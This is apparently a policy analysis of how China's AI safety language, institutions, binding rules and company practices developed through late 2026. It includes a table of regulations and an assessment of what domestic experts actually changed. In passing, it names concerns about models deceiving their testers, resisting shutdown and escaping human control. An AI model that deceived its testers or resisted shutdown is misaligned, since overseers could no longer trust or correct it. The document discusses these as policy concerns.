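Lee's division of the ministries into two camps explains well why nobody powerful argued for a slowdown. It explains the safety framework less well, because the internet regulator, which she places in the political control camp, supervised the documents that warn about models escaping human control. Lee acknowledges that the line between the camps is blurry. The experts may have made progress because a regulator that wanted to control information was also willing to take responsibility for keeping AI under human control.

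Other sceptics think that Chinese officials trust the state to cope. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. A government with China's powers could do this faster than most. That would help if the AI were running in a Chinese data centre, but not if copies of an open model were already on computers in fifty countries. China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, goes further and argues that China's understanding of safe AI is fundamentally different from other countries'. This is true of the official texts on political content, but harder to maintain about the *Qiushi* article, whose description of the danger would fit easily into a statement by Western scientists.

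### Binding measures in December 2026

Official language is cheap, so the law is a better test of priorities. These are the main measures that companies, researchers or courts have to take into account, together with the export controls proposed in October:

| Measure | Status | Main subject | Does it deal with catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | Issued 2021 | News feeds, prices and workers' schedules | No |
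| Rules on synthetic media, and later labelling rules | Issued 2022 and 2025 | Deepfakes and other generated content | No |
| Measures on generative AI | Issued 2023 | Security assessments, mainly to prevent politically sensitive answers | No, though officials could add dangerous capabilities to the assessments |
| AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Support for AI, with a general commitment to monitor and assess risks | Only in principle, since it sets no test or limit |
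| Measures on ethics reviews | Issued April 2026 | Advance review of AI projects | Possibly, if a committee chooses to look for it |
| Ban on AI partners for minors | Issued 2026 | Chatbots that imitate people | No |
| Supreme People's Court opinion on AI | Issued autumn 2026 | Who pays when AI causes harm | Only after the harm |
| Export controls on AI | Proposed October 2026 | Foreign access to Chinese technology | Perhaps as a side effect |

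None of these requires a developer to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon or resist being shut down, and none sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

The court opinion comes closest to recognizing that more autonomous systems deserve more caution. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, a victim of AI that runs only as software must show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. Under the official commentary, greater autonomy increases the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. The standard is stricter for robots. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is a poor defence against a disaster because no company could pay for one.

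Writing for DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted that Xi's speech would lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies could release. No national rule of this kind seems to have appeared by early December, though less than five months had passed.

The export controls are the most interesting case because they could restrict the release of powerful models. The commerce ministry had been leading official discussions of them since June. The options ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) called the controls a proposal, although some headlines in October described them as if they had already taken effect.

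The purpose seems to be mainly economic and strategic. The newsletter China AI Dispatch comments on a Reuters report that officials want to control Chinese models because other countries now depend on them. Officials had also discussed punishing leaks of AI technology under the national security law. Arcesati thought in July that the discussion could reflect worry about either unsafe models or losing know-how.

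The details of the export controls would help settle this. Strict controls on exporting a model's weights would in effect ban its open release. If officials choose which models to control by their ability to help with cyberattacks or pathogens, the rule would be China's first binding limit on dangerous capabilities. If they choose by commercial value, it would be industrial policy that incidentally keeps some dangerous models out of foreign hands. Xi's speech doesn't settle the question because, according to Schaefer, he both reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI and called for new laws and regulations.

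### How well the four explanations fit

Diplomacy explains CnAISDA best. Singer and colleagues, the most sympathetic to the experts, concede that the government probably supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. In a later article for AI Frontiers, they added that the association had so far done little of substance about global-scale risks. But if joining those discussions had been China's only motive, its interest in AI safety should have faded in 2025, when the American government turned away from the subject. Instead, Chinese warnings became more detailed, often in Chinese documents that few foreigners read.

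No evidence could count against the diplomatic explanation if it accounted for both rising and falling interest. It would do so if its defenders argued that the American retreat left a gap for China to fill. Lu makes a version of that argument when she says that global leadership requires China to engage with shared concerns.

China copied the form of several measures from other countries. The institute came fifteen months after the British and American ones, and the company commitments came seven months after those made in Seoul. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's software, for its risk evaluations. But China kept the word "safety" when Britain and the United States dropped it. Chinese researchers seem to have copied foreign scientists and testers more than foreign governments.

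Chinese models' approach to the frontier fits the timing after January 2025 better than the other explanations. Lu argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the models themselves as a distant, low-priority problem and thought regulating their use was enough. Singer and colleagues add that China blocks most foreign AI services, so a danger from a Chinese model would probably trouble its leaders more than one from a foreign model. Analysts told Shen (2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*) that tighter regulation might be imminent as Chinese models caught up. The concern also spread beyond internationally connected academics to Zheng and the head of CAICT.

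The growing strength of Chinese models cannot explain how official concern about AI safety began. The Third Plenum and the first version of TC260's framework both came in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 showed how close Chinese companies were to the frontier. Stronger models also give officials more to lose from restrictions. A speaker on the Sinica Podcast described the state as balancing the competitiveness of Chinese models against cybersecurity and controllability, and the leaders first responded to R1 with enthusiasm.

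Alarm about American models, rather than Chinese ones, is also a rival cause. The most alarming events of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack, involved American systems. Chen Yixin's warning about Anthropic's Mythos shows that an official can take advanced AI very seriously as a foreign threat. That kind of fear encourages a government to build AI faster.

Persuasion fails Chan's test so far, because the state has not yet made a large sacrifice that only a fear of catastrophe would explain. The leaders could still be sincere, since they may believe that the danger is real but years away, or that China would be less safe if it slowed down alone. Xue Lan was more hopeful in August. In a television interview described in 第一财经's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), he took the agreement between China and the United States to hold talks as a sign that there was now both consensus and willingness. The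 article links this to the 2024 paper in *Science* that he had signed. The paper did come before the agreement, but both governments still waited two years.

Most likely, experts introduced the idea and kept it under discussion, diplomacy gave them an official platform, and more capable models made officials more willing to listen.

### Where the experts made a difference

The four tests of individual influence (timing, access, distinctive content and what would have happened otherwise) give different results for language, institutions, rules and company conduct:

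| Effect | Did the experts argue for it first? | Did they reach the people who decided? | Is there content that points to them? | What was likely without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official language | Yes, Gao Wen's paper came five years before Xi's speech | Probably, through committees, lectures and party media | Self-improving AI, deception and resistance to shutdown | Similar warnings, but later and vaguer |
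| Institutions | Yes, for an AI safety institute | Yes, though nobody has published a record of how | The name on Zeng Yi's slide | Perhaps a diplomatic body run by a ministry |
| Binding rules | Yes, for ethics reviews and for powers to halt development | Yes on ethics, unclear on the rest | Little | Much the same rules |
| Company conduct | Yes, for risk frameworks and dangerous-capability tests | Partly, through CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory | References to American companies' frameworks | Some testing, mostly for content and cybersecurity |

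The evidence that these experts influenced policy is strongest for the language of official texts. Officials who worried about AI without outside help would probably have written about disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks. The concern that models might deceive their testers is much more specialized, and it appeared in official texts after scientists had spent years describing it. Foreign scientists deserve part of the credit, since the Chinese experts were often passing on work by others.

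The experts got a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes, but the state kept this association small and gave it no power over companies. A government that mainly wanted a presence abroad would have done much the same. The experts' own influence is clearer in the subjects the association covers, because its first document mentions existential risks, which it had no need to do if it was created only for diplomacy.

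So far, almost nothing in China's binding rules needs these experts' influence to explain it. The existing rules suit a government concerned with information, industry and public order, and would probably look similar if Yao had never returned to China.

Companies are changing their conduct, but it is hard to say why. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. In autumn 2026, AI Safety in China covered a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks, and the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Companies have their own reasons for such measures, including foreign customers and fear of regulators. Lee argues that they still worry most about politically sensitive content, which can put a whole business at risk.

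Of these examples, Z.ai's staged release comes closest to meeting Chan's test, because a company loses users and attention when it delays a release. It isn't clear whether officials asked for the staging. If they did, and did so because of what attackers could do with the model, it would be better evidence of a change in the state's priorities than any of the speeches.
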